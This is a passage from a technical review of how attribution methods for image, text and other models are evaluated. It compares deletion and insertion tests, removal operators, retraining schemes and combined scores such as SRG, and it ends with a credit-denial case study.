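This filler removed information while keeping images closer to the training data than the fixed fills did. Picard and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the optimiser may not find the best image. Zero activation is also a property of the whole blank image, and a patch of it pasted into a photograph has edges and a new context that the network may respond to.

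Picard and colleagues judged the filler by how much information it removed and how familiar the images remained. Deletion and insertion can still disagree when a filler does well on both. Even on a linear model, changing the filler only means choosing another b, which changes which contributions the tests measure.

### Retraining on masked inputs

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed making the classifier familiar with the filler instead. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes attributions for the whole dataset, removes the top features from every image and trains a new classifier on the result. Low accuracy means the attributions found the important features. The evaluator has to repeat this for each method and each removal level. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

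Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace part of this result to negative attributions. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with negative scores in the image until the end, and a negative score doesn't mean a pixel is uninformative. In a photograph of a kite, some of the kite's pixels had negative scores and remained after the evaluators removed 90% of the image. A retrained classifier can learn to recognise kites from the remaining pixels.

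Converting logits to probabilities is one source of such scores. Suppose a patch in a two-class model raises the "goldfish" logit by 1 and the "shark" logit by 2. The patch supports goldfish but lowers the goldfish probability, so an accurate attribution for that probability is negative. Ranking by absolute value avoids this leak, but it doesn't help with redundant features, which the original model may ignore and a retrained one can learn to use.

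Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top features and remove the rest, which is LeRF deletion with retraining. They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG on three small datasets with 90% of the features removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, and IG ranked first on one dataset and last on another. When Cai and colleagues kept the top features instead, IG ranked first on all three datasets.

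This makes the results consistent between datasets, but the two orders still disagree. Cai and colleagues set aside one order because its results contradicted the theory behind the attribution methods. They expected IG to win because it defines a missing feature by a reference value. Their test also replaced removed features with that same value. By Pham and colleagues' reasoning, this gives IG an advantage, so its win is weak evidence that keeping features is the more accurate test.

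Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the attributions describe the original classifier but the accuracy is that of a new one. To limit the difference, Cai and colleagues propose fine-tuning the original classifier. The version that needs the least compute updates only the last layer. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The rankings on the small datasets stayed the same. The last layer could still learn from traces of the mask in the features below it, so the leak that Rong and colleagues described may be smaller but won't necessarily disappear.

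On ImageNet, they fine-tuned the last layer twice, once on images that kept the top features and once on images without the features of largest absolute score. They report the area between the two accuracy curves, where larger is better:

| Method | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Input × gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| IG | 21.50 | 3.31 |
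| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed IG | 30.07 | 30.05 |

IG falls from second place to fourth on the transformer, where its curves nearly match those of a random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be almost flat along most of IG's path, or that interacting features may cancel out. With the function (x₁ − x₂)², for example, IG assigns zero to both features at the point (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), although changing either feature alone changes the output. Smoothed IG adds noise to the points on the path, which breaks the cancellation.

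### Removing one patch at a time

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth avoid heavily altered images by removing only one patch at a time. They train a classifier on images with one patch missing, then remove each patch of a test image in turn and record how much the output drops. The in-domain single deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation between these drops and the attributions. The test images are altered in the same way as the training images, which keeps them in-domain. Because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, the mask can't reveal the class. They report consistent results across training runs and across different fills for the missing patch.

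IDSDS can't show a conflict between the two orders because it measures only the first step of deletion, repeated for every patch. It also misses how patches interact for the same reason. In the three-feature "and" model, which needs a1 and a2 together, attributions equal to the drops from removing each feature alone would get a perfect IDSDS. But the order they produce has the worst deletion AUC. If two features are interchangeable, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a perfect IDSDS requires ranking both equal to any features that don't affect the output, even though the model needs at least one of the two.

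The repaired tests also give conflicting results on smoothing. Hesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made every method worse. Rong and colleagues found that IG with SmoothGrad ranked first in both orders on CIFAR-10 with noisy linear imputation and retraining, and Cai and colleagues got their best results from a smoothed version of IG. The studies used different networks and datasets, and somewhat different smoothing procedures. Even so, the two orders can agree under one repair while another repair supports the opposite conclusion.

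### Graded removal in language models

For language models, some evaluators remove tokens with a probability that depends on their attribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes two such scores, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. If token i has an attribution s_i between 0 and 1, Soft-NS keeps it with probability s_i and otherwise replaces its internal vector with zeros. Soft-NC removes it with probability s_i. Both measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, relative to the change from blanking the whole text. A higher score is better on both.

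Unlike ordinary deletion and insertion scores, these scores depend on the size of the attributions as well as their order, and Huang and Chan point out that this creates a bias. A method with a higher average attribution keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, which tends to improve both scores. In the extreme case, a method that gives every word an attribution of 1 keeps the whole text in the sufficiency test and blanks all of it in the comprehensiveness test. It scores 1 on both, the maximum for sufficiency, so the two tests agree on a high score for an explanation that doesn't distinguish between any two words.

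The correction compares all methods at the same expected share of kept words, π. It raises every attribution s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average of s_i^α equals π. For instance, attributions of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. A power of ½ changes them to 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7 and keep the same order. A method that gives every word the same score now does no better than random masking. Evaluators repeat the test for values of π from 0 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve.

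The correction removes the advantage of high averages, but each draw still keeps a token whole or replaces it with zeros, so individual inputs can be as unfamiliar to the model as in an ordinary deletion test. The evaluator must also decide whether the model recomputes its attention (the weights with which tokens draw on one another) after the removal or reuses the weights from the full text. Recomputing lets the model rely more on the remaining words, while reusing the old weights mostly isolates the effect of losing the missing words' content.

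Huang and Chan tested the corrected scores on Llama and Mistral models. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

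## Do symmetric or combined scores remove the dependence on the removal operator?

Combining the deletion and insertion scores removes only part of the removal operator's influence. The simplest combination, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. The subtraction cancels any effect that depends only on how many features are missing. But changing the operator can also change which features contribute most to the output, which can change how SRG ranks the attribution methods.

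### What the subtraction cancels

As Hama and colleagues showed, a random order of the features has the same expected AUC on both tests. Call this expected area R. Blücher and colleagues start from how much a method improves on it:

gain on deletion = R − deletion AUC

gain on insertion = insertion AUC − R

SRG = gain on deletion + gain on insertion = insertion AUC − deletion AUC

R cancels out of the sum, so a random order has an expected SRG of zero under any operator. An insertion AUC of 0.3 is worse than random if R is 0.5 but better if a harsher filler lowers R to 0.2, whereas an SRG of 0.1 is better than random in both cases.

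The same cancellation occurs whenever a new operator changes the score of every input with k real features by the same amount h(k). Each curve passes through one input of every size from 0 to n, so both areas change by the average of h and SRG stays the same.

Such a shift doesn't change how methods rank on deletion or insertion alone either, because it moves every method's area by the same amount. Cancelling it makes SRG values easier to compare between operators but can't make SRG's rankings more consistent. Any improvement in consistency must come from adding the gaps between methods on the two tests. If method A beats method B on both tests, A also has the higher SRG. If each method wins one test, the one that wins by more has the higher SRG. For example, if A wins on insertion by 0.05 and loses on deletion by 0.02, its SRG is higher by 0.03.

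### What the subtraction discards

SRG leaves out the sum of the two areas, which equals v(N) + v(∅) minus the average interaction term J. A method with an insertion area of 0.4 and a deletion area of 0.1 gets the same SRG as one with an insertion area of 0.7 and a deletion area of 0.4, although the first scores better on deletion and the second on insertion.

Interactions still affect SRG, but in a more limited way. Subtracting the two formulas of Hama and colleagues gives

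SRG = sum over groups of Δ_u × [n + 1 − first(u) − last(u)] / (n + 1)

where Δ_u is the contribution of a group of features, and first(u) and last(u) are the positions of its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked members. A group counts as if it were a single feature halfway between those two positions. The distance between them, which is what makes the two tests conflict, has no effect.

For a pair of features, this is equivalent to giving each member half of the pair's contribution, and Shapley values split it in the same way. So if no interaction involves more than two features, SRG depends only on each feature's Shapley value φ_i and its position p_i in the ranking:

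SRG = sum over features of φ_i × (n + 1 − 2p_i) / (n + 1)

The order with the highest SRG is then the Shapley order. The "or" and "and" models have the same Shapley values, so every order had the same SRG in both. The Shapley order also has the higher SRG in the example where Hama and colleagues found that it scores worse on insertion and better on deletion. For groups of three or more, the order with the highest SRG can differ from the Shapley order, because SRG doesn't depend on the positions of the middle members, while Shapley values give every member an equal share.

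In models with at most pairwise interactions, SRG rankings can therefore depend on the operator only through the Shapley values. Shapley values do depend on the operator, because they are averages of differences in v, and the operator is part of the definition of v.

### A linear model where SRG changes sign

The linear model with weights 1 and 3 and input (4, 2) shows the problem. Its Shapley values are (x_i − b_i)w_i, where b_i is the fill value for feature i.

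| Fill | Shapley values of features 1 and 2 | SRG, order 1, 2 | SRG, order 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 6 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The order that puts the second feature first has an SRG of +2/3 with one fill and −1/3 with the other, so it goes from better than random to worse than random. SRG can't correct a disagreement between operators when the rankings from both tests change together, as they do here.

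Subtraction therefore doesn't remove the dependence in general. It could still work well in practice if the operators that evaluators use mostly shift all methods' scores together without changing the ranking of contributions. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### Measuring how much of the original class survives

Blücher and colleagues use R itself to describe operators. They call it the reference out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. A high value means that the model still gives the original class a high probability after random parts of the image have gone. They compared five operators:

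| Operator | What replaces a removed superpixel |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average colour of the dataset |
| Train set | Content from a random training image |
| Histogram | A single colour drawn from the same image |
| cv2 | A classical inpainting algorithm's estimate from the surrounding pixels |
| Diffusion | Content from a generative model that uses the rest of the image as context |

They also varied the number and shape of the superpixels. The shapes ranged from squares through SLIC segments (which group nearby pixels of similar colour) to segments from the Segment Anything Model (which outline whole objects). They used three classifiers, two ResNet50 models trained differently and a vision transformer.

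R-OMS varied most with the choice of removal operator, typically by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the superpixel shape. Diffusion gave the highest scores. The train-set operator gave low scores, although its patches come from real photographs, because content from another image doesn't match what remains of the original.

These choices also affect one another. With larger superpixels, R-OMS rose for the three simple operators and fell for the two inpainting ones, because small gaps are easier to inpaint. Object-shaped segments also raised it for the simple operators, probably because the outline of the filler reveals the object. The model's training also mattered. The ResNet50 trained with the newer recipe, which uses heavily altered images, still recognised the right class when plain colour covered much of the picture, while the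 standard version did not.

Blücher and colleagues treat a high R-OMS as a sign that the model's output on altered images is reliable. But the score would also be high if the operator had restored the missing evidence, as in the husky example of Picard and colleagues. A result on the vision transformer partly answers this objection. Diffusion gave nearly the same R-OMS as leaving patches out, which can't restore any evidence, and the model's internal representations of the remaining patches were also similar. However, R-OMS averages over random masks, so it might not reveal how well the operator restores the snow, which the ranking specifically selects in the husky example.

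### Forty set-ups and seven rankings

For the main experiment, Blücher and colleagues combined the five operators with four superpixel counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two ResNet50s, which gives 40 set-ups. They left the transformer and the different superpixel shapes out of this comparison. In each set-up, they used 100 ImageNet images to rank saliency, IG, versions of both averaged over noisy inputs, input × gradient, LRP and a random order. For the pixel-level methods, they averaged the attributions within each superpixel.

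| Score | Distinct rankings in 40 set-ups | Variance of LRP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on deletion | 17 | 0.0110 |
| Gain on insertion | 23 | 0.0128 |
| SRG | 7 | 0.0005 |

The remaining disagreements under SRG involved neighbouring methods low in the ranking, while deletion and insertion also disagreed about the top places. Blücher and colleagues describe SRG as up to ten times more stable, but the variances they report differ by a factor of more than 20. The standard deviations, which are on the same scale as the scores, differ by a factor of about five.

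SRG is the sum of the two gains, so its variance can be this small only if the gains have a correlation of about −0.98. For LRP, when a change of set-up lowered one gain, it raised the other by nearly the same amount. We would expect this if these set-ups mainly changed R.

R also limits how far each test can separate the methods. An AUC of probabilities lies between 0 and 1, so a method can improve on a random ordering by at most R on deletion and 1 − R on insertion. If R is 0.1, even a perfect deletion curve improves on a random one by only 0.1. Blücher and colleagues measured the average distance between the methods' curves in each setup. This distance correlated with R-OMS at 0.88 for deletion and −0.92 for insertion, so deletion separates methods best when R-OMS is high, and insertion when it is low.

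This explains how SRG can rank methods consistently across operators when neither deletion nor insertion does. R-OMS is high with the diffusion operator, where deletion shows the larger gaps between methods, and low with the train-set operator, where insertion does. In the three-method example that opens the paper, deletion with the diffusion operator and insertion with the train-set operator give the same ranking. If the test with the larger gaps determines the SRG ranking, SRG gives that same ranking with both operators.

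That agreement is an empirical result for these methods, networks and operators. No mathematical identity guarantees that insertion under a harsh operator produces the same ranking as deletion under a mild one, and in the linear example the two rankings differ.

The highest SRG that a ranking can reach still depends on the model, the image and the operator. Blücher and colleagues conclude that SRG breaks the dependence on the operator, because the two limits add up to a best possible score of R + (1 − R) = 1 under every operator. But a ranking can reach 1 only if the model's score drops to zero as soon as the top feature is removed and rises to 1 as soon as that feature appears on a blank input. Few models behave this way. If an additive model relies on all its features equally, every order has an SRG of zero. In the "or" model, the best order reaches 0.05.

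### Shapley values that depend on the test's operator

In one comparison in the same paper, SRG rankings do change with the operator. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four of the five operators, then scored each version under each of these operators, using 25 superpixels and the standard ResNet50.

| Operator in the test | Versions of the Shapley values, highest SRG first |
|---|---|
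| Mean | Mean, train set, histogram, cv2 |
| Train set | Train set, histogram, mean, cv2 |
| Histogram | Train set, histogram, mean, cv2 |
| cv2 | cv2, train set, histogram, mean |

The cv2 version ranks first, by 0.048, when the test also uses cv2. With any other operator it ranks last, 0.037 to 0.072 behind the best version. Some of the other gaps are tiny. For example, the train-set version beats the histogram version by 0.0015 under the histogram operator.

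Pham and colleagues found this advantage of a matching operator in text, and SRG doesn't remove it. A matching operator helps on both tests, so subtracting one score from the other adds the two advantages instead of cancelling them.

Blücher and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. Under cv2, even the worst-matched Shapley values had an SRG of 0.40. The next best methods were LRP at 0.35 and PredDiff at 0.33, followed by saliency at 0.25, IG at 0.23 and input × gradient at 0.05. The choice of operator therefore mattered less than the choice between Shapley values and the other methods. The lead of Shapley values isn't surprising, since ordering features by Shapley value maximises SRG when features interact only in pairs. That result doesn't carry over exactly to this experiment, where the Shapley values describe the logarithm of the probability and larger groups of superpixels may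 interact.

### The test by Picard and colleagues

Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 12 attribution methods and 10 operators, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50V2. The rankings still changed with the operator. In an appendix, they describe SRG as just as unstable as deletion and insertion, but in the main text they say only that it doesn't remove the dependence entirely. They plot the rankings but give no measure of agreement, so we can't compare the size of the changes with the seven rankings in the earlier study.

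They think the results differ because Blücher and colleagues used removal operators that keep images fairly familiar but remove little information.

The train-set operator complicates this explanation. It removes a lot of information by the R-OMS measure, because the original class quickly loses its probability. But Picard and colleagues measure removal by how far the model's logits fall overall. Patches from another photograph contain evidence for other classes, so they could keep the logits large while hiding the original object. An operator can therefore remove a lot of information by one measure and little by the other.

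The studies also differ in several other ways:

| | Blücher and colleagues | Picard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings compared | Six methods and a random order | 12 methods |
| Operators | Five | 10 |
| Features removed | 25 to 5,000 superpixels | Pixels |
| Output on the curves | Probability | Logit |
| Networks | Two ResNet50s | One ResNet50V2 |

Any of these could make the rankings less stable. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, while six methods and a random order form 21, so neighbours in the ranking have more chances to swap places. Averaging attributions within superpixels smooths fine-grained heatmaps, which removes some of the contrast behind the conflicts on ResNet-50. Logits are unbounded, so the argument that the two gains share a total range of 1 doesn't apply to them. A few images with very large logits can also dominate an average.

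Only the dataset-mean operator appears in both studies. To test Picard and colleagues' explanation, an evaluator could add their noise and frequency operators to the earlier set-ups while keeping the superpixels, probabilities and methods the same. If the SRG rankings became unstable, the operators would be responsible. The present comparison shows that SRG rankings aren't consistent in every reasonable set-up, but it doesn't show which of the differences between the studies made them inconsistent.

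### Using SRG with a single operator

Some later work relies on SRG to compensate for using only one operator. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared more than 300 versions of attribution methods that mask parts of the image, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks. They always replaced removed pixels with the image's mean colour, and they cited SRG's greater reliability as a reason for choosing it.

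In experiments with SRG, the way an image was divided into segments affected the score more than the formula that turns model outputs into attributions. For RISE, switching from grid squares to SLIC segments and scoring individual pixels instead of whole segments raised the average SRG from 0.159 to 0.188. With SLIC segments and pixel scores, replacing the RISE formula with that of LIME, SHAP or PredDiff lowered the average, but never below 0.176.

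This large experiment did not test the effect of the removal operator. The R-OMS results suggest that the operator could matter, because image-shaped segments helped plain fills but hindered inpainting. SLIC's advantage could therefore be smaller with an inpainting operator.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the same difference between areas to tune an attribution method for models that take the activity of genes in a cell as input. The evaluators mask genes in both orders, compute the area between the two curves and choose the LRP propagation rules that score best for each network. For one model that predicts how cells respond to an intervention, the difference was 0.491 or 0.508, depending on how they computed gene relevance. Rules chosen with a single way of masking genes may suit that removal operator better than others.

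### Comparing a ranking with its reverse

In 2025, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, proposed a similar subtraction for a different purpose. A raw quality score doesn't tell a user whether a better explanation exists. Comparing it with the score of one random explanation helps, but that score varies from draw to draw. They therefore compare an explanation e with its inverse, which assigns the same attribution values in the opposite order:

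Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) = quality of e − quality of the inverse of e

QGE can use any quality measure. For the pixel-flipping measure in the QGE paper's main experiments, the quality of e is its insertion AUC. The quality of the inverse is the AUC from inserting the least relevant features first, which equals the deletion AUC. With this measure, QGE is therefore the same score as SRG, apart from small differences in how the two papers average the steps.

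They tested QGE on two small datasets where they could check every possible order of the features. Avila has 10 features and 3,628,800 orders, and Glass has nine features and 362,880 orders. For five inputs from each dataset, they ranked all the orders by QGE and by the original insertion score, then compared the two rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.70 on Avila and 0.74 on Glass. Comparing each explanation with random ones instead took more than six random draws per explanation to reach the same agreement.

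Eiras-Franco and colleagues wanted QGE to preserve the original ranking, so a τ below 1 counts as a shortcoming. We can also use τ to work out how often deletion and insertion conflict. On Avila, a τ of 0.70 means QGE reversed about 15% of the pairs ranked by insertion. A reversal requires a conflict in which the gap on deletion is larger than the gap on insertion. Each such conflict has a matching one between the two inverse orders, where the gap on insertion is larger. If we ignore ties, the total share of conflicts is therefore twice the share of reversals, or about 30% of pairs on Avila and 26% on Glass. These figures cover all possible orders, most of which no attribution method would produce.

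They also report that the QGE values of all orders are centred on zero. This follows from the definition, since reversing an order changes the sign of its QGE. The result confirms that a QGE of zero is average, but it doesn't show whether the score is stable across removal operators.

On small models trained with masked inputs, QGE again preserved the insertion ranking better than a comparison with one random explanation did, whether the evaluators masked features with zeros or with averages. Each test used the same removal operator for QGE and insertion, so the results don't show whether QGE would rank the methods the same way with zeros as with averages.

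### Combinations that punish an uneven result

Subtracting the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC lets a good score on one test make up for a bad score on the other. A harmonic mean, which some evaluations of graph neural networks use for a similar pair of scores, allows less of this. If x is the insertion AUC and y is 1 minus the deletion AUC, so that higher is better for both, the harmonic mean is 2xy / (x + y), which is near zero if either x or y is near zero.

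The two combinations can rank the same methods differently, as they do for two of the three orders in the "or" model:

| Order | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | SRG | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a1, a2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.514 |
| a1, b, a2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.455 |
| a1, a2, b | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.463 |

SRG ranks the order a1, b, a2 above a1, a2, b, while the harmonic mean reverses them. The harmonic mean penalises a1, b, a2 for doing well on only one of the tests. Written in terms of g (which is SRG) and s, the sum of the two areas, the harmonic mean is

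(1 + g)/2 − (s − 1)² / [2(1 + g)]

The second term depends on the sum of the deletion and insertion areas, so a shift that changes both areas equally can change the harmonic mean even though it cancels in SRG. Suppose a harsher operator lowers the score by 0.3 whenever one or two of the three features are missing. Every area falls by 0.15, so the rankings on deletion, insertion and SRG stay the same. But the harmonic mean rises to 0.500 for a1, b, a2 and stays at 0.463 for a1, a2, b, so these two orderings swap places.

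A random order also gets a different harmonic mean under each operator. If its deletion and insertion areas both equal R, its harmonic mean is 2R(1 − R), which is 0.50 when R is 0.5 and 0.18 when R is 0.1. The harmonic mean therefore depends on the operator in a way that SRG doesn't, but it rules out methods that do well on only one test.

### Keeping the two scores apart

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* argues that some conflicts between the orders are unavoidable, and proposes a comparison that allows for them. For example, one pixel of a flag can greatly improve a prediction when little else is visible, because it reveals the flag's colour. The same pixel adds almost nothing once the pixels around it, which have the same colour, are visible, so both tests can be correct about that pixel even when their results differ.

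The paper also objects to using a single ranking for explanations of every size. If an explanation has only two pixels, one from the sky and one from the water may be the best clue that a picture shows a ship, but with 64 pixels, an outline of the ship may be better. The area under the curve combines results for all sizes, but a fixed ranking can't switch from the sky and water pixels to the outline as the explanation grows.

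The proposed evaluation, double-sided remove and reconstruct (DoRaR), fixes the number and size of the patches that an explanation may select. It then measures accuracy twice, once from the selected patches (a₁) and once from the rest (a₂). One method is better than another only if its a₁ is at least as high, its a₂ is at least as low, and it uses no more patches and no larger ones. If neither method is better by this rule, the two are incomparable.

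In a test on handwritten digits, each method selected four of 49 patches. LIME had an a₁ of 58.6% and an a₂ of 89.8%, while plain gradients had 18.1% and 90.8%. LIME was better on both, since a higher a₁ and a lower a₂ are better. If we apply the same rule to the two areas in the "or" model, the orders a1, b, a2 and a1, a2, b are incomparable, because neither is better on both areas. SRG and the harmonic mean disagree on this pair.

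DoRaR also uses a different removal operator. It fills the gaps with random values from the training data, then trains one generative network to rebuild a complete image from the selected patches and another to rebuild one from the rest. The original classifier then scores the rebuilt images. The evaluators train these networks separately for each attribution method, so the rebuilt images should resemble the classifier's training images more than images with plain filler do. But a₁ and a₂ then depend on what the generative networks can reconstruct as well as on what the classifier uses. A different operator could also change both accuracies and reverse a clear win, even though DoRaR can declare two methods incomparable.

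### Scaling by the best and worst possible scores

A separate problem is that the attainable range of scores can differ between models, so the same score can be good on one model and poor on another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) studied this in text models in *Normalized AOPC*. They start with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in the model's output as words are removed. They call it comprehensiveness when the most relevant words are removed first.

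They illustrate the problem with two additive models, each with four features and an output of 1. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Even with perfectly correct attributions, comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies on fewer features. Interactions move the limits as well:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
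|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for feature 1 or 2, plus 0.3 for feature 3 or 4 | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 for features 1 and 2 together, plus 0.3 for features 3 and 4 together | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The worst order on the second model scores higher than the best order on the first. In trained models the limits varied too. On one dataset, the average upper limit was 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

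normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Their formula subtracts the highest possible score in the numerator, but their algorithm subtracts the lowest, which gives the intended scale from 0 to 1.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which they did for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts, they used a beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. Keeping five candidates was enough on most datasets, but one needed 1,000. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. Keeping one candidate takes 325 runs per limit for an image with 25 superpixels, and would take more than a billion for an image with 50,176 separate pixels.

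On a single input, rescaling can't change the ranking of attribution methods, because it subtracts the same number from all their scores and divides by the same range. Over many inputs, it can change the ranking because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. It can also change comparisons between models, which was the main aim of rescaling. Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models, replacing removed words with a mask token, or with the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2. They varied the models and datasets but did not compare removal operators.

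In the linear example, rescaling puts the scores from both removal operators on the same scale, but the ranking still reverses. The order that puts the second feature first is the best possible with a fill of 0 and the worst possible with a fill of 1.5, so its normalised score drops from 1 to 0.

Rescaling does change the result when an evaluator averages over operators, which Blücher and colleagues suggest is possible with SRG because its values are stable. Without rescaling, averaging over the two fills gives an SRG of +1/6 to the order that ranks the second feature first and −1/6 to the opposite order. They differ only because the range of scores is twice as wide with a fill of 0. After rescaling, each order averages 0.5 and the two tie.

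## Which test should an evaluator use or report when the two conflict?

The choice depends on how someone will use the explanation. Deletion is better for testing whether removing the listed features changes the output, and insertion is better for testing whether those features are enough to produce it. A benchmark that isn't designed for a particular use should report both, under the same removal operator. There are also arguments for using one test, or one combined score, by default.

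### Arguments for a default

The argument for deletion is that it starts from a real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. Novello and colleagues use this contrast only to explain their results. Picard and colleagues come closer to recommending deletion, since they think it could be reliable with a suitable operator. But none of the existing operators they tested was suitable, and their own blank image is only a better compromise. Until a suitable operator exists, deletion rankings will keep changing with the choice of filler.

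Another proposal is to remove the least relevant features first, since replacing unimportant features should barely change the model's output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses this order on MNIST and ranks methods by the fractional change in the output, with the smallest change ranked best. IG came first, ahead of both versions of the paper's own method, FullGrad. In a separate digit-flipping test, a FullGrad version came first and IG third. The paper suggests that IG may have benefited from the black filler, since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and that the two tests may complement each other.

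This proposal doesn't by itself avoid the unfamiliar images, because a complete LeRF deletion curve is the insertion curve in reverse. An evaluator can avoid them by stopping early, but then the test covers only the bottom of the ranking. In the goldfish example, methods A and B both rank gravel last and water second to last, so their scores are identical after two removals, and the evaluator still can't tell whether the head or the tail should rank first.

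An evaluator who reports both tests doesn't have to choose between two properties that may both matter. But this doesn't help a reader who has to pick one method, and authors can still put the favourable result in the abstract.

A combined score such as SRG gives a single ranking, and in one set of experiments that ranking was much steadier across operators. However, it doesn't show how a method does on either test alone. In the goldfish example, method A starts with the patch that has the most effect by itself, and method B starts with the patch whose removal does the most damage. Both have an SRG of 0.26, so the score can't tell an evaluator which method to use to find either patch.

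### Starting from the claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no default can determine which test to use, because requiring an explanation to be accurate is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation means. A reader can take a heatmap as a prediction of how far the score will move, as a ranking of features, or as a selection of the top few, and can interpret the selected features as either necessary or sufficient.

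To make the choices visible, they split every test into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a favourable response to each one. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. In the notation used here, four common tests look like this:

| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
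|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, as area over the curve | Input without the top k features, for each k | v(N) − v(N without S_k) | Mean |
| Insertion AUC | Input with only the top k features, for each k | v(S_k) | Mean |
| Infidelity | Randomly perturbed inputs | Squared gap between the predicted and actual drop, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input with a random feature set of fixed size replaced | Actual drop, paired with the summed attributions of the set | Correlation |

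Deletion and insertion aggregate model scores in the same way, but they differ in the comparisons they make and in whether a low or a high score is favourable. The last two tests use the size of the attributions, so they suit a reader who takes the heatmap as a prediction of score changes. Deletion and insertion don't test that reading.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that tests conflict because they make a shared meaning of faithfulness precise in different ways. An evaluator resolves that kind of conflict by asking which version fits the use. The paper 's authors reject two other explanations. The first is that people mean different things by faithfulness, which they reject because all the tests judge an explanation by the model's outputs on altered inputs. The second is that the tests measure one agreed quantity with different errors, in which case averaging deletion and insertion would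 be sensible. They reject this because each test fits their framework exactly, with its own comparisons and assessment, so the tests define different quantities.

Depending on the setting, the removal operator could be a source of measurement error or part of the question the evaluator is asking. In a benchmark on photographs, grey and noise are often two ways of trying to hide a region. In lending, the replacement values define whom the applicant is compared with.

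### What the credit-denial case settles

Their case study comes from lending. When a creditor in the United States denies a loan, the law requires a notice with the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when the creditor uses a machine learning model. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and computes Shapley values for the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. The notice names the factors with the largest values.

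Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this procedure as a test of notices. The comparisons replace random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. The assessment pairs each resulting drop in the score with the share of the notice's factors that the group contains, and the aggregation is the correlation between the drops and the shares. This test ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as the bank's procedure does. Shanklin and colleagues examine only the comparisons and leave the assessment and aggregation to future work.

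The setting clearly supports using a reference applicant close to the approval boundary. The notice has to explain why the creditor denied the loan instead of approving it, and one example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Such a reference also shows the applicant where the application fell short. The bank's procedure allows this choice, but the published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. A different reference can put a different factor first, as with the fills of 0 and 1.5 in the linear model.

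How to treat interactions between features remains an open question. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything on its own. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally between the first two features, so a notice listing the top two reasons would include only delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

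Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives two factors no credit when either alone would trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that dividing joint effects and pointing applicants to useful corrections are competing considerations, and that there is no legal rule for choosing between them.

### Two plain uses

The same example shows what the deletion and insertion tests contribute. We set the reference applicant's score to 0, which gives this applicant a score of 9.5, and assume that the lender denies anyone who scores above 3.5.

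| Factors named | Score with only these factors | Score after correcting these factors |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5, denied | 4.0, denied |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 3.0, approved | 2.5, approved |

Delinquency and inquiries do better on the insertion step because together they are enough to justify a denial, but an applicant who fixed both would still be turned down. Utilisation and delinquency do better on the deletion step because fixing both would win approval, although those two problems alone would not have led to a denial.

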